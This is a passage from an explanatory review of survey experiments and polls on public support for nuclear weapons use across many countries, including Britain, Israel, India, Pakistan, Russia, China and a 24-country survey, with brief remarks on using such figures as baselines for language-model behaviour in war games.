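In *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Pelopidas and Egeland objected that several polls had found relatively strong opposition to nuclear use in France, Britain and the United States. The polls and the experiment differ strikingly for Britain, the least willing of the four publics. In YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma*, 6 percent of Britons thought it would be acceptable for the United Kingdom to use nuclear weapons first, and 83 percent thought it would not. Yet in the experiment, about half of the British public was prepared to support a nuclear strike on the Libyan laboratory, which would be first use, when it worked better than the alternative.

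Pelopidas and Egeland think that different survey techniques measure different layers of opinion, all of them real, and that the right technique depends on what the researcher wants to know. A related worry is that an alarming news story stirs up too much emotion. Dill and colleagues answered that their respondents may not have been emotional enough, because a person reading an invented article at home feels little of the fear that a real plot would cause.

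Part of the difference may be that the polls don't describe a situation. When YouGov asked about Britain being attacked with nuclear weapons, 55 percent supported a nuclear counterattack, nine times the share who accepted first use. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, 54 percent of Americans supported using nuclear weapons in response to a chemical or biological attack on the United States. That result came from an ordinary poll question, yet it is close to what Dill and colleagues found using a news story. The two aren't fully comparable, because the poll concerned retaliation and the Libya article concerned prevention. Still, a single sentence about what the enemy has done seems to make people much more willing to support nuclear use, so the article's emotional effect can't be the whole explanation.

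The tie between the French and Americans and the Israeli lead would be more convincing if other teams had found them with other scenarios, but such replication is rare in this field. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched the research published since the end of the Cold War. They found 256 suitable articles, but only some evidence that occasional one-off studies were turning into a coordinated field. Two pieces of work overlap with the four-country experiment, one covering Israelis and Americans and the other Americans and Britons.

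### Reminders of death in Israel and the United States

Horschig (2021), in *An Illusional Nuclear Taboo*, asked when people become more willing to endorse a preemptive nuclear strike on a foreign country. The study drew on terror management theory, a psychological theory about how people cope with knowing they will die. When something reminds people of their own death, they tend to hold on more tightly to their group and its values and become more hostile to whatever threatens these. Researchers usually create the reminder by asking people to write a few lines about dying.

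Horschig surveyed Israelis and Americans and compared their average support for a nuclear strike before and after a reminder of death. People who had been reminded were more likely to support the strike. Their political ideology, religion and how threatened they felt also made a significant difference. In *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, Horschig explains the reminder's effect as a kind of defence, in which people depart from their moral principles because a nuclear strike seems an effective way to destroy the source of the danger.

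The article in the Libya experiment described a gas attack on the reader's own city, which is itself a reminder of death. If such reminders raise support, the article raised it somewhat in all four countries, and may have raised it more in Israel, where many people have lived through attacks. Part of Israel's higher support could then come from recent experience rather than a lasting difference in values. Horschig's dissertation found that Israeli support for hawkish policies rose with violent events between 1984 and 2018, which is some evidence for this. *Kettles of Hawks* measured Israeli support before the Hamas attack of October 2023, so its rate may be a poor estimate of Israeli opinion now.

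Horschig's results agree less well with the ranking. Americans facing an existential threat showed support similar to that of Israelis, whereas Dill and colleagues found clearly higher support among Israelis. The scenarios differ, and "similar" rates can still be several points apart. The difference may also be partly due to the samples, because Horschig included Arab citizens of Israel, whom most Israeli surveys leave out. Horschig reports that including them did not reduce the overall openness to nuclear weapons, although they tend to be more opposed to the use of force and so should lower the national rate. For example, if they made up a fifth of a sample and were 20 points less willing than Jewish Israelis, the Israeli rate would be 4 points lower than in a sample of Jewish Israelis alone. A study that uses "the Israeli public" as a baseline should therefore state whether its sample included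 Arab citizens.

### Americans and Britons judging the same war

In April and May 2021, 2,350 Americans and Britons took part in an experiment on whether people object more to nuclear or to chemical weapons. After the researchers removed those who could not recall what kind of strike they had read about, 1,068 Americans and 1,070 Britons remained.

Respondents read that North Korea had invaded the South and that a coalition led by the United States and Britain had declared war on it. American aircraft had already destroyed the North's nuclear and chemical weapons, so it could not retaliate with them. The coalition had sent 175,000 troops, who had driven the invaders back but were now advancing slowly through the North with heavy losses. The coalition's commander proposed forcing a surrender with a bombing campaign, nuclear strikes or chemical strikes, depending on the version. Respondents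 then rated how much they approved.

Across the United States and Britain, 43 percent approved of the bombing, 21 percent of the nuclear strikes and 14 percent of the chemical strikes. People objected more to chemical weapons even though they expected nuclear weapons to kill more civilians. Approval of both the nuclear and the chemical strikes was significantly lower in Britain than in the United States. Since the two samples were almost the same size, the American rate for the nuclear strikes must have been somewhat above 21 percent and the British rate somewhat below it.

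This scenario has an advantage over the Libya article for comparing Americans and Britons, because both publics judged the same strike by the same coalition against the same enemy. In the Libya article, Americans judged an American strike and Britons judged a British one, so Britons could have been less willing because they trusted their government less or doubted that it could carry out the attack. Those doubts should matter much less when the two countries act together. Britons were still less willing, which makes a real difference in attitude more likely.

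Only 21 percent approved of nuclear strikes in this experiment, compared with just over 59 percent in Sagan and Valentino's Iran survey, although both studies asked about approval. Any of three differences could have lowered the rate. In this experiment's story, North Korea had attacked an ally, whereas Iran had sunk an American ship in the Iran survey. Participants were also not told how many soldiers the strikes would save, and they came from an online panel with quotas for gender and politics.

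The expected number of civilian deaths made no significant difference to support. Different groups read estimates from 25,000–40,000 up to 100,000–160,000, and some read no estimate. This result seems to conflict with the Libya experiment, where more deaths meant less support. One possible reason is that the Korean story mentioned heavy losses but gave respondents no figure to weigh the civilian deaths against. Each person also saw only one estimate, and 50,000 deaths may feel much like 100,000 to someone who has not seen both. Approval also hardly changed in the Iran survey when the death toll rose twentyfold.

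The researchers also measured retributiveness, using three questions about retribution and one about the death penalty. More retributive respondents did not favour any particular kind of strike. If people chose nuclear weapons as a harsher punishment, the most retributive respondents should have especially favoured them. The result fits better with the idea that a wish to punish raises support for force in general. Older people were more likely to approve of the bombing but less likely to approve of the nuclear strikes, the reverse of the age pattern in the Iran surveys.

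A follow-up survey of 596 people, half from each country, asked what they associated with the two weapons. Most considered them equally immoral, but 60 percent associated modern, powerful countries more with nuclear weapons, and only 6 percent more with chemical weapons. The researchers suspect this helps explain the results, because a nuclear strike, unlike a gas attack, fits people's picture of what a country like theirs might do. They expect larger differences between countries in a comparison that includes, for example, Indians or Pakistanis.

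### One language and two rates

Ordinary polls also find less support for using nuclear weapons among Britons than among Americans. In a YouGov poll, 55 percent of Britons said they would support nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on their country, compared with 72 percent of Americans in the Chicago Council's survey. The questions were not identical, so the 17-point gap is approximate. This is the best supported of the differences among the four publics, because Britons were less willing than Americans in the Libya experiment, the Korea experiment and these polls, which used different enemies, questions and samples.

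Its cause is less clear. The Korea researchers, following Dill and colleagues, suggest three explanations: Americans are more punitive, their country has already used nuclear weapons in war, and they are generally more willing to approve of military force. All three are plausible and could easily reinforce each other. For instance, Americans who learned at school that the bomb ended the war with Japan may be more likely to believe that another one would work.

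Translation cannot explain the difference between Americans and Britons, since both read their stories in English. The French, most of whom speak another language, were about as willing as the Americans to use nuclear weapons, while the British were less willing. Language is therefore a poor guide to which publics will have similar rates, and "English speakers" is too broad a baseline, because a model could choose the nuclear strike more often than Britons but less often than Americans on the same story.

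## India, Pakistan, Russia, China, South Korea and Japan

The Americans, Britons, French and Israelis in these experiments mostly judged hypothetical strikes on enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as terrorists in Libya or North Korea after American aircraft had destroyed its arsenal. India and Pakistan are neighbors and rivals that both have nuclear weapons, and their forces clashed in 2019 and for four days in May 2025. If fear of retaliation makes people reluctant to use nuclear weapons, Indians and Pakistanis should be among the most reluctant.

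### A war over Kashmir

In early 2023, researchers ran the same survey experiment in India and Pakistan. Gallup Pakistan interviewed 2,000 adults door to door, and the polling firm CVoter interviewed 4,155 adults in India by phone.

Pakistani respondents heard that India had attacked a Pakistani military base in Kashmir, which both countries claim. Indians heard the same story with the countries swapped. In both versions, the defending army fought back, and the attacker then hit a military base in the defender's homeland, in rural Punjab for Pakistan and rural Gujarat for India. Some respondents, chosen at random, heard that this second strike was conventional. The others heard that it used a low-yield nuclear weapon, usually defined as 10 kilotons or less (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). The death toll was the same either way, so any difference in the answers should come from the type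 of weapon.

Respondents then chose how their own country should reply, and every option was a strike. One group chose between a conventional strike and a low-yield nuclear strike, which would kill equal numbers of people. A second group could also choose a high-yield nuclear strike, which would kill several times as many. A third group had the same three options as the second, with added descriptions of what each would do to people and their surroundings.

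The researchers focused on low-yield weapons because Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces than India, has built them to deter it. A threat to use a small bomb on a battlefield should deter India better than a threat to destroy Indian cities, which is harder to believe because India could destroy Pakistani cities in return. But people may also be more willing to use a small bomb, which might turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In the 1960s, American strategists called the line between the two kinds of war a "firebreak", after the cleared strips that stop forest fires from spreading.

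### What Indians and Pakistanis chose

Among respondents who could choose only between a nuclear and a conventional reply, 59.2 percent of Indians and 60.9 percent of Pakistanis chose the nuclear one. The researchers had predicted that most would choose the conventional reply, because people elsewhere had been less willing to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state and because a strike across a shared border could harm the attacker's own land and citizens.

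With three options, the enemy's first strike made a large difference in Pakistan and very little in India. These are the researchers' estimates for respondents who correctly remembered which weapon the enemy had used (the Indian figures are approximate):

| Public and enemy's first strike | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistanis, after a conventional strike | 51% | 38% | 12% |
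| Pakistanis, after a low-yield nuclear strike | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Indians, after a conventional strike | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Indians, after a low-yield nuclear strike | 28% | 40% | 32% |

About half of Pakistanis chose conventional weapons when India had used only those, but only a quarter did after India had used a nuclear weapon. Most Indians chose a nuclear response in both cases, and the difference of about 4 points could plausibly be due to chance.

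The rows for a conventional attack show support for first use, which was about half in Pakistan and over two-thirds in India, although India's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. By contrast, in a Gallup poll soon after the 2019 clash, most Pakistanis had opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with India. A detailed story about an attack on the homeland may produce more support than a general question, as it seems to in Britain.

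The researchers conclude that the Indian public would be more likely to push its leaders to escalate than to restrain them, so Pakistan's small nuclear weapons might make a crisis worse. That worry is reasonable, but the survey measured what people would want after a strike, not whether the threat of a low-yield strike would have deterred India from attacking. A Pakistani general who knew that about seven in ten Indians would want a nuclear reply might also be more reluctant to use these weapons.

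### Hostility towards the rival

Respondents also rated how warmly they felt towards the citizens of six countries, including their own, and the researchers used these ratings to measure compatriot partiality. Some 53 percent of Indians and 42 percent of Pakistanis felt very much warmer towards their compatriots than towards the rival country's citizens. Only about 6 percent of Indians and 5 percent of Pakistanis felt that much warmer towards their compatriots than towards Chinese, Russians, Britons and Americans on average.

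Among respondents who had three options without the added descriptions, those most hostile to the rival were 10 or 11 percentage points more likely to choose the high-yield strike and less likely, by about the same amount, to choose the conventional one. Hostility made no significant difference to these choices among respondents who heard about effects such as fireballs and radiation. The descriptions had much less effect on the public as a whole. They moved about 5 percent of Indians from the high-yield strike to the conventional one, but only when Pakistan's attack had been conventional, and had no similar effect in Pakistan. They also didn't make hostile respondents less willing to choose the low-yield bomb.

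Many of those who chose the low-yield strike over the high-yield one said they wanted to limit the damage, and some wanted to spare civilians. A typical Pakistani answer was "we need to take revenge from the [Indian] army, not the general public". Among people who said they wanted to escalate the war, 30 percent of Pakistanis and 28 percent of Indians mentioned revenge or just punishment, compared with about one in ten of everyone else.

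The interview method could have affected the answers. Pakistanis were interviewed at the door and may have felt pressure to choose severe replies to sound loyal, while Indians were interviewed by phone and may have paid less attention. Both problems make it harder to compare the two countries than to compare people within either one.

### When another country fires the weapon

Indians also supported nuclear use against enemies that could not retaliate. In a 2016 survey experiment by Sagan and Valentino, just over half of respondents were willing to use nuclear weapons against a terrorist group based in Pakistan. Schwartz got a similar result in 2021, in one of four experiments that varied the country carrying out the strike.

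Three of the four experiments used a story closely based on one by Press and colleagues, in which a country has just used a nuclear weapon to destroy an underground Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory, unintentionally killing 1,000 civilians. The fourth used Sagan and Valentino's scenario of a war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians. All four took place online, with just over 650 respondents in the Indian experiment and about 800 to 900 in each of the three American ones.

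Share approving of the nuclear strike, by the country that carries it out:

| Respondents and target | Own country | Ally or partner | Other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, terrorist laboratory (June 2021) | 53.8% | France 54.3% | Pakistan about 44%, Russia about 40% |
| Americans, Iranian city (July 2021) | 53.7% | Israel 48.9% | not asked |
| Indians, terrorist laboratory (September 2021) | 55.7% | United States 54.5% | Pakistan about 37% |
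| Americans, terrorist laboratory (December 2021) | 62.9% | not asked | Russia about 47% |

People in both countries approved much less when a rival fired the weapon than when their own country did, even though the target and the death toll were the same. Approval was not significantly lower in either country when an ally or partner fired it. Schwartz explains this with virtuous violence theory, which holds that people usually support violence because they think it is morally right, especially when it protects their own group. Allies seem to count as part of the group. In the first experiment, 89 percent of those who thought the strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17 percent of those who thought it unethical. But Schwartz notes that some people may first decide whether they support a strike and then find a moral reason.

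Before collecting the data, Schwartz predicted that people would approve less of an ally's strike than of their own country's. The data did not support this prediction, so the published explanation came after the result and needs a new test more than the result does.

The fourth experiment also included conventional strikes on the laboratory. Among Americans, 73 percent approved of a conventional strike by the United States and 63 percent approved of a nuclear one. For Russian strikes, approval was about 49 percent for conventional and 47 percent for nuclear. Americans approved less of Russian strikes of either kind, so their lower approval of Russian nuclear use isn't good evidence of a norm against nuclear weapons. A baseline that uses such a figure partly measures what Americans think of Russia.

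Americans judged the same American strike in the first and fourth experiments, six months apart, and their approval differed by 9 points. With only about 200 people judging each version, a gap that size is just within the range of chance. A difference of a few points between India and the United States in these experiments is therefore little evidence that the two publics differ.

In Schwartz's Iran experiment, 53.7 percent of American respondents approved of an American nuclear strike, but only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to withdrawing. The share who preferred a strike to continuing the ground war was 55.6 percent in Sagan and Valentino's 2015 survey and 45.9 percent in the 2024 surveys. Schwartz suggests that the norm against nuclear use may have grown somewhat stronger. If so, it did not grow steadily, because the 2024 figure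 is higher than Schwartz's from 2021.

### Conflicting findings in China

Some scholars would expect the Chinese public to be unusually restrained. Foreign Policy's *China's Nuclear Taboo Isn't as Strong as It Seems* traces this expectation to writers such as John Fairbank, a historian of China who argued in 1974 that Confucian culture downgrades warfare. An online survey by Naomi Egel and R. Lincoln Hines, *Chinese Views on Nuclear Weapons* (2021), seemed to support this expectation, finding strong opposition to using nuclear weapons.

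Later reports suggest the opposite. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz, 2024) lists China with the United States, Britain, France and Israel as countries where a majority or near-majority would support their own government using nuclear weapons if the strike made the military more effective or saved the lives of the country's soldiers.

That condition probably explains much of the conflict. A person can oppose nuclear weapons in general and still choose to use one when the benefit in a story is large, as many Britons apparently did. Egel and Hines's result would then reflect Chinese people's starting view, and the later results how far a particular crisis can move them from it.

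China's official policy may also contribute to the difference. The government has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so a general question may prompt people to repeat this familiar policy. They may not think it covers the decision described in a detailed war scenario. The two kinds of survey may also have reached different people, or people may have become more willing in the years between them. An experiment that randomly gave Chinese respondents either the general question or the war scenario would separate the effect of the question from differences in respondents and timing.

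None of this evidence suggests that Confucian culture makes nuclear use unthinkable to most Chinese people. But "majority or near-majority" is too vague to compare a language model with.

### Russians before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia is the only country here where researchers asked the public about nuclear use against the same enemy before and after a major war began. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (Smetana and Onderco, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of a representative sample of 1,507 Russians. They read about a war with NATO in the Baltic states in which Russia was losing and its government was considering a limited strike to avert defeat. Respondents were significantly more opposed to a nuclear strike than to the same use of conventional missiles. They disapproved of a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as they did of nuclear strikes in a war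 that had escalated further. Their top concern was civilian suffering, whichever weapon they had read about.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian politicians and television commentators began talking openly about nuclear strikes. In June 2024 the researchers surveyed Russians again, this time polling 1,600 people through the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) reports that 29 percent agreed with a limited nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland to avoid defeat in the Baltics, compared with 28 percent in 2021.

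About the same share, roughly 28 percent, supported a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine when the alternative was losing Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. A demonstration explosion over the Black Sea had 36 percent support, but almost two-thirds disagreed with it.

Two years of war and nuclear threats therefore seem to have changed total support very little. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* attributes this stability to two opposing changes. Nuclear use has come to seem more normal in Russian society, which should raise support, but people also worry more about NATO retaliation, which should lower it. If this is right, support could rise quickly should that fear fade.

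Russians could find nuclear use easier to imagine without wanting it any more than before. That would reconcile the stable figures with Russia.Post's *The Use of Nuclear Weapons No Longer Seems Unthinkable in Russia* (2024), which presents a sociologist's reading of Levada polls and whose title seems to contradict those figures. Even if support didn't rise, nuclear use becoming easier to imagine would weaken a taboo in Tannenwald's sense.

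Ordinary polls found even less support for a nuclear strike on Ukraine. *Putin's Nuclear Threats Scare Russians Too* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that in March 2023, 88 percent of Russians said they would not support one and 10 percent said they would. In a poll reported in Smeltz's *Most Russians Oppose Using Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine*, 69 percent thought using a tactical nuclear weapon there could never be justified, 23 percent thought it justified only if the other side used one first, and 3 percent thought it justified without that condition. The experiment probably found more support partly because, in its scenario, refusing to strike meant losing Crimea.

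The difference disappears for strikes on NATO countries. In the March 2023 poll, 65 percent opposed such strikes, slightly fewer than the 71 percent who opposed the strike on Poland in the 2024 experiment. So a detailed story doesn't always make people more willing to use nuclear weapons, and can also remind them of what they would be risking.

Russians might also hide their opinions because they live in a repressive state, but it isn't obvious which answer they would think safer. The Kremlin's statements have been more careful than those of television commentators, and a nervous respondent could reasonably imitate either. If many people were repeating the loudest commentators, support should have risen after 2022.

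### South Koreans and Japanese

South Korea and Japan have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend them, using its own if necessary, under what is known as the nuclear umbrella. Their citizens are therefore judging a strike that the United States would probably carry out for them against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

Schwartz reports that in a 2020 experiment by political scientist Lauren Sukin, most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with Russia or North Korea, even when the enemy had threatened to use its own. More people in both countries were willing to use them after the enemy had carried out a nuclear strike.

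Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022), in *Under the Umbrella*, showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans a realistic emergency alert about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. They chose this crisis because people should be especially likely to want nuclear retaliation in it. Support was still low in all three countries, though it varied between them. It rose when North Korea used nuclear weapons first, but remained limited.

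Deaths among American troops stationed in the ally's country didn't make Americans more supportive of nuclear retaliation against North Korea. In the Iran surveys, support did rise with the number of American soldiers at risk, but a strike on Iran would have saved those soldiers, whereas retaliation against North Korea would come after the troops had died. Americans may be more willing to use a nuclear weapon to prevent deaths than to avenge them.

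The Japanese public was especially reluctant to support using nuclear weapons. In a nationally representative crisis simulation in 2018, 85 percent would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear strike on Japan. By comparison, about three-quarters of Pakistanis in the Kashmir experiment chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a much smaller nuclear strike.

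The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably helps explain the Japanese answer, but Japan is also within range of North Korean missiles, so its people have a practical reason to fear a longer nuclear exchange. *External Threats and Public Opinion* (2023), which reports an experiment on whether Japan should acquire its own nuclear weapons, found that public aversion may weaken if the United States withdraws its protection, North Korea tests more weapons or South Korea moves towards an arsenal. However, wanting to own a nuclear weapon is different from wanting to use one, and many people want one to deter an attack.

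### What a nuclear-armed enemy changes

Across these studies, people are usually less willing to support a nuclear strike when the enemy can retaliate in kind. The obvious reason is that retaliation can outweigh the strike's benefits. Suppose a strike would save 20,000 soldiers, but the enemy might respond by destroying a city of 500,000 people. If the chance of that response is more than 4 percent, the expected deaths from retaliation exceed the number of soldiers saved. Even someone who cares only about compatriots should then reject the strike.

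Low support for using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy may reflect fear of retaliation, so it is weak evidence of a moral norm. Schwartz therefore used targets without nuclear weapons to test the norm separately from deterrence. He expects that support would have been lower if the targets had been able to retaliate.

But fear of retaliation cannot explain all of the reluctance. Russians opposed a nuclear strike on Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and no NATO guarantee, as much as one on a NATO base. Smetana and Onderco infer from this that Russian aversion goes beyond fear of retaliation. That is fair, though some respondents may have expected NATO to respond to a strike on Ukraine as well. Only 21 percent of Americans and Britons approved of nuclear strikes on North Korea in a scenario where it had already lost its nuclear weapons.

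India and Pakistan are the clear exception, because majorities there chose nuclear responses against an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The list of options probably inflated the figures, since Indians who opposed every kind of attack still had to pick a weapon, whereas Russians could disagree with the nuclear strike. But Press and colleagues' American respondents also had to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike, and only about one in five picked the nuclear one when both were equally likely to work, so forced choice alone can't explain a share of three in five.

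The nuclear weapon was also small, and the conventional reply would have killed just as many people. This removed the usual reason for preferring conventional bombs, that they spare civilians. The weapon's small size may also have made retaliation seem less dangerous, if respondents believed that an exchange of small bombs would stay small. Some who chose the conventional reply said they wanted to avoid provoking a nuclear war, but fear of retaliation persuaded only a minority.

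South Asia probably stands out mainly because it combines an attack on the homeland, a territory that both publics care about deeply, and intense hostility towards one neighbour. In the Baltic scenario, the Russians were facing defeat in a war outside their country. Asking Russians or South Koreans the Kashmir questions, with the same answer options, would show how much of the difference comes from the region and how much from the questionnaire.

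The right figure to compare a model with also depends on whether the enemy in the test can retaliate. Touchent's fictional rival had no nuclear weapons, so a launch rate from that game is best compared with answers about Iran or a terrorist laboratory. Answers about Kashmir or the Baltics are a better match for the choices of Payne's models, which played leaders whose rivals could fire back.

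## Worldwide polls and the gap between moral views and approval of strikes

The experiments in the previous sections covered only a few countries, most of which have nuclear weapons or an ally that has promised to use them on their behalf. In June 2023 the political scientists Lauren Sukin, J. Luis Rodriguez and Stephen Herzog asked 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents about owning, banning and using nuclear weapons. Herzog later presented the results at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which summarised the talk in *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (2025).

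The survey firm Cint and its subsidiary Lucid recruited the respondents online. Sample sizes ranged from 810 in Taiwan to 2,011 in the United States. The firms used quotas to match each country's mix of ages and genders, which doesn't guarantee that a sample is typical in other ways. The 24 countries include five of the nine nuclear-armed states, but not Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

In this opinion poll, the researchers asked the same people a general moral question and questions about particular uses of nuclear weapons, so the results show how consistent each person's answers are. The researchers did not randomly give people different versions of a story, as they would in a survey experiment.

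### Whether nuclear use can be moral

Across all 24 countries, 45 percent of respondents strongly disagreed that "the use of nuclear weapons can be morally justified", 20 percent somewhat disagreed, 27 percent somewhat agreed and 8 percent strongly agreed. The researchers counted only strong disagreement as belief in the nuclear taboo. The table gives the share who strongly disagreed in 20 of the countries.

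| Country | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral | Nuclear position |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 70% | US guarantee |
| Italy | 62% | US guarantee |
| Germany | 61% | US guarantee |
| Mexico | 61% | Neither |
| Czech Republic | 57% | US guarantee |
| Japan | 57% | US guarantee |
| Sweden | 54% | US guarantee |
| Turkey | 53% | US guarantee |
| South Korea | 50% | US guarantee |
| **All 24 countries** | **45%** | |
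| Britain | 44% | Own weapons |
| South Africa | 41% | Neither |
| United States | 38% | Own weapons |
| Egypt | 37% | Neither |
| France | 36% | Own weapons |
| Taiwan | 35% | Neither |
| Saudi Arabia | 31% | Neither |
| China | 28% | Own weapons |
| Nigeria | 27% | Neither |
| Indonesia | 26% | Neither |
| India | 25% | Own weapons |

Britons were more opposed than Americans or the French, who were about equally opposed, as in the Libya experiment. None of the five nuclear-armed states had a majority who strongly disagreed. The researchers find this unsurprising because those governments have reasons to present their arsenals as legitimate. They suggest that nearby threats explain the low figures in Taiwan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. They find the results in Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa more puzzling, since all three have ratified the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, and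 South Africa built and later dismantled its own.

The ranking depends partly on counting only strong disagreement. If people who somewhat disagreed are included, a majority in every country except India and Nigeria rejected the idea that nuclear use can be moral. One could therefore report either that most Chinese people think nuclear use is immoral or that fewer than three in ten firmly think so. Horschig cites an even higher figure from March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when 85 percent of Central and Eastern Europeans said no situation would morally justify using nuclear weapons.

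### Approval of an American strike

The same respondents also said whether they would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to an attack on one of its allies. The enemy attacked with conventional weapons in one version of the question and with nuclear weapons in the other. Most respondents considered a Russian attack on a NATO country other than their own, but Australians considered a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and Egyptians considered an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia.

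After a conventional attack, 53 percent approved of the United States using nuclear weapons first. Approval ranged from 30 to 67 percent across the 20 countries that got the question about an ally, with majorities in 13 of them. After a nuclear attack, approval in those 20 countries ranged from 62 to 87 percent and averaged about 74.

The researchers did not ask this question in China, and people in India, Indonesia and Japan considered an attack on their own country instead:

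| Country attacked | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral | Approve of US nuclear use after a conventional attack | Approve of US nuclear use after a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 25% | 43% | 54% |
| Indonesia | 26% | 54% | 76% |
| Japan | 57% | 59% | 77% |

Indians were the least likely of these three publics to reject nuclear use on moral grounds, but also the least likely to approve of it here, perhaps because the strike would be American. India has its own nuclear weapons and no American guarantee of protection, so Indians who would readily support an Indian strike may not want the United States to fight a nuclear war on India's behalf.

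Everyone who was asked about a strike judged an American one, so only Americans judged a strike by their own state. The French figure therefore reflects French views of both nuclear weapons and the United States, including its promises to its allies. Schwartz found that who fires the weapon can change approval a great deal, and said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Could "No Nukes!" Be a Historical Artifact?* that policymakers wrongly assume the public would react especially severely to nuclear use. The 24-country results support Schwartz's view of the public for strikes that defend a US ally, but they don't show how the same people would react to a Russian or Chinese strike.

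Some of these approval rates are also much higher than those from other studies. In the 2018 crisis simulation in Japan, 85 percent of participants would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a nuclear strike on Japan, but in the 2023 survey 77 percent approved of American retaliation for a nuclear attack. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats between the two studies. The studies also used different samples and questions. The 2023 survey asked whether people approved, which tends to produce higher figures than asking what they would choose.

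*Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023) reports a February 2023 poll of Americans and Britons that also found much less enthusiasm. Respondents were strongly reluctant to support nuclear retaliation for an imagined Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Ukraine is not a NATO member, so they may have thought their countries had made no promise to defend it. Some respondents had read about nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from a large nuclear war could cause. Among voters for the governing party in either country, support for retaliation was a third lower in those who had read about it than in those who had not.

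### How one person can hold both views

Anyone who thinks nuclear use can never be moral should oppose every strike. If everyone were consistent in this way, approval of a strike could not exceed 35 percent, the share who said nuclear use can be moral. Since about 74 percent approved of retaliation, roughly four in ten people must have approved of it while denying that nuclear use can be moral.

The gap appears even among people with firm moral views. In Slovakia, 70 percent of respondents strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral, and at least 62 percent approved of retaliation after a nuclear attack. Those shares add up to 132 percent, so at least 32 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

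The totals across all the countries are more compatible with a taboo against first use. Overall, 45 percent strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be moral, and 53 percent approved of a nuclear response to a conventional attack. These groups probably overlap, but the totals alone don't prove it, because the two percentages add up to less than 100.

In every country polled, at least 68 percent supported the United Nations treaty that would ban all nuclear weapons. Support was about 75 percent in countries with an American guarantee and 77 percent in non-nuclear countries without one. Yet majorities in eight countries would approve if their own government built nuclear weapons or expanded its arsenal, including 85 percent in Egypt, 75 percent in India and 69 percent in South Korea. Even in Mexico, which has ratified the treaty, 41 percent would approve of a Mexican nuclear weapon.

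The researchers scored each respondent from 0 to 3 on support for deterrence and from 0 to 3 on support for disarmament, to see how often one person held both kinds of view. The most common result was 2 on both. In every country a majority held at least one view of each kind, and the pattern was much the same among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who worked in policy, so ignorance is unlikely to explain it. However, it takes little to count as holding competing views. A person who supports the ban and approves of retaliation qualifies, though it is consistent to want a world without nuclear weapons and believe that a country attacked with one may respond.

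Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog offer several explanations without choosing between them. People may want other countries to disarm while keeping weapons for their own, much as Americans tell pollsters they want both lower taxes and more public services, hoping that someone else will pay. Or they may prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want protection until that is achievable. Herzog calls this flexibility "strategic morality" and told VCDNP, "It's not either/or, it's if/then". The researchers also suggest that people see protecting their families and country as a moral duty, which can outweigh their moral objection to nuclear weapons.

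Large majorities supported a worldwide ban, but only 31 percent wanted the United States to reduce its arsenal on its own, which supports the idea that people want disarmament only if others disarm too. But this doesn't explain the answers to the moral question, which did not depend on what other countries do. Many people may have answered it with Hiroshima in mind and later seen a response to an aggressor as a different act. Others may approve of a strike they still consider wrong, because the alternative seems worse.

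Many people may also have no settled view. The researchers allow for this, and GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* gives it some support. In 27 countries without nuclear weapons, 36 percent supported their country developing them, 37 percent opposed it and 27 percent were neutral. In many of these countries, large shares of respondents didn't know whether their country already had nuclear weapons, or wrongly believed that it did. People who know so little about the subject could easily give conflicting answers without noticing.

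### The Italian survey

Battistelli and Farruggia asked people who reject nuclear weapons in general why they do. In January 2025 they surveyed 802 Italian adults, representative by age, gender and region, who chose between two statements. About 81 percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Another 10 percent agreed that they are only more powerful and that using them may be appropriate in some cases, and 9 percent didn't know or gave no answer.

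Each statement makes two claims, so people who think nuclear weapons are fundamentally different but acceptable as a last resort had no statement that matched their view. That probably raised the 81 percent somewhat. In the same survey, 79 percent thought nuclear weapons should be prohibited and that no state should have them, according to *Armi nucleari* (2025), published by Archivio Disarmo, the Italian disarmament research institute that ran the survey.

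The 653 people who had said "always wrong" then gave their main reason:

| Main reason for calling nuclear use always wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| Serious and lasting harm to civilians | 51% |
| Possible nuclear retaliation | 15% |
| It is immoral in itself | 12% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| The precedent it would set | 8% |
| It breaks international law | 6% |

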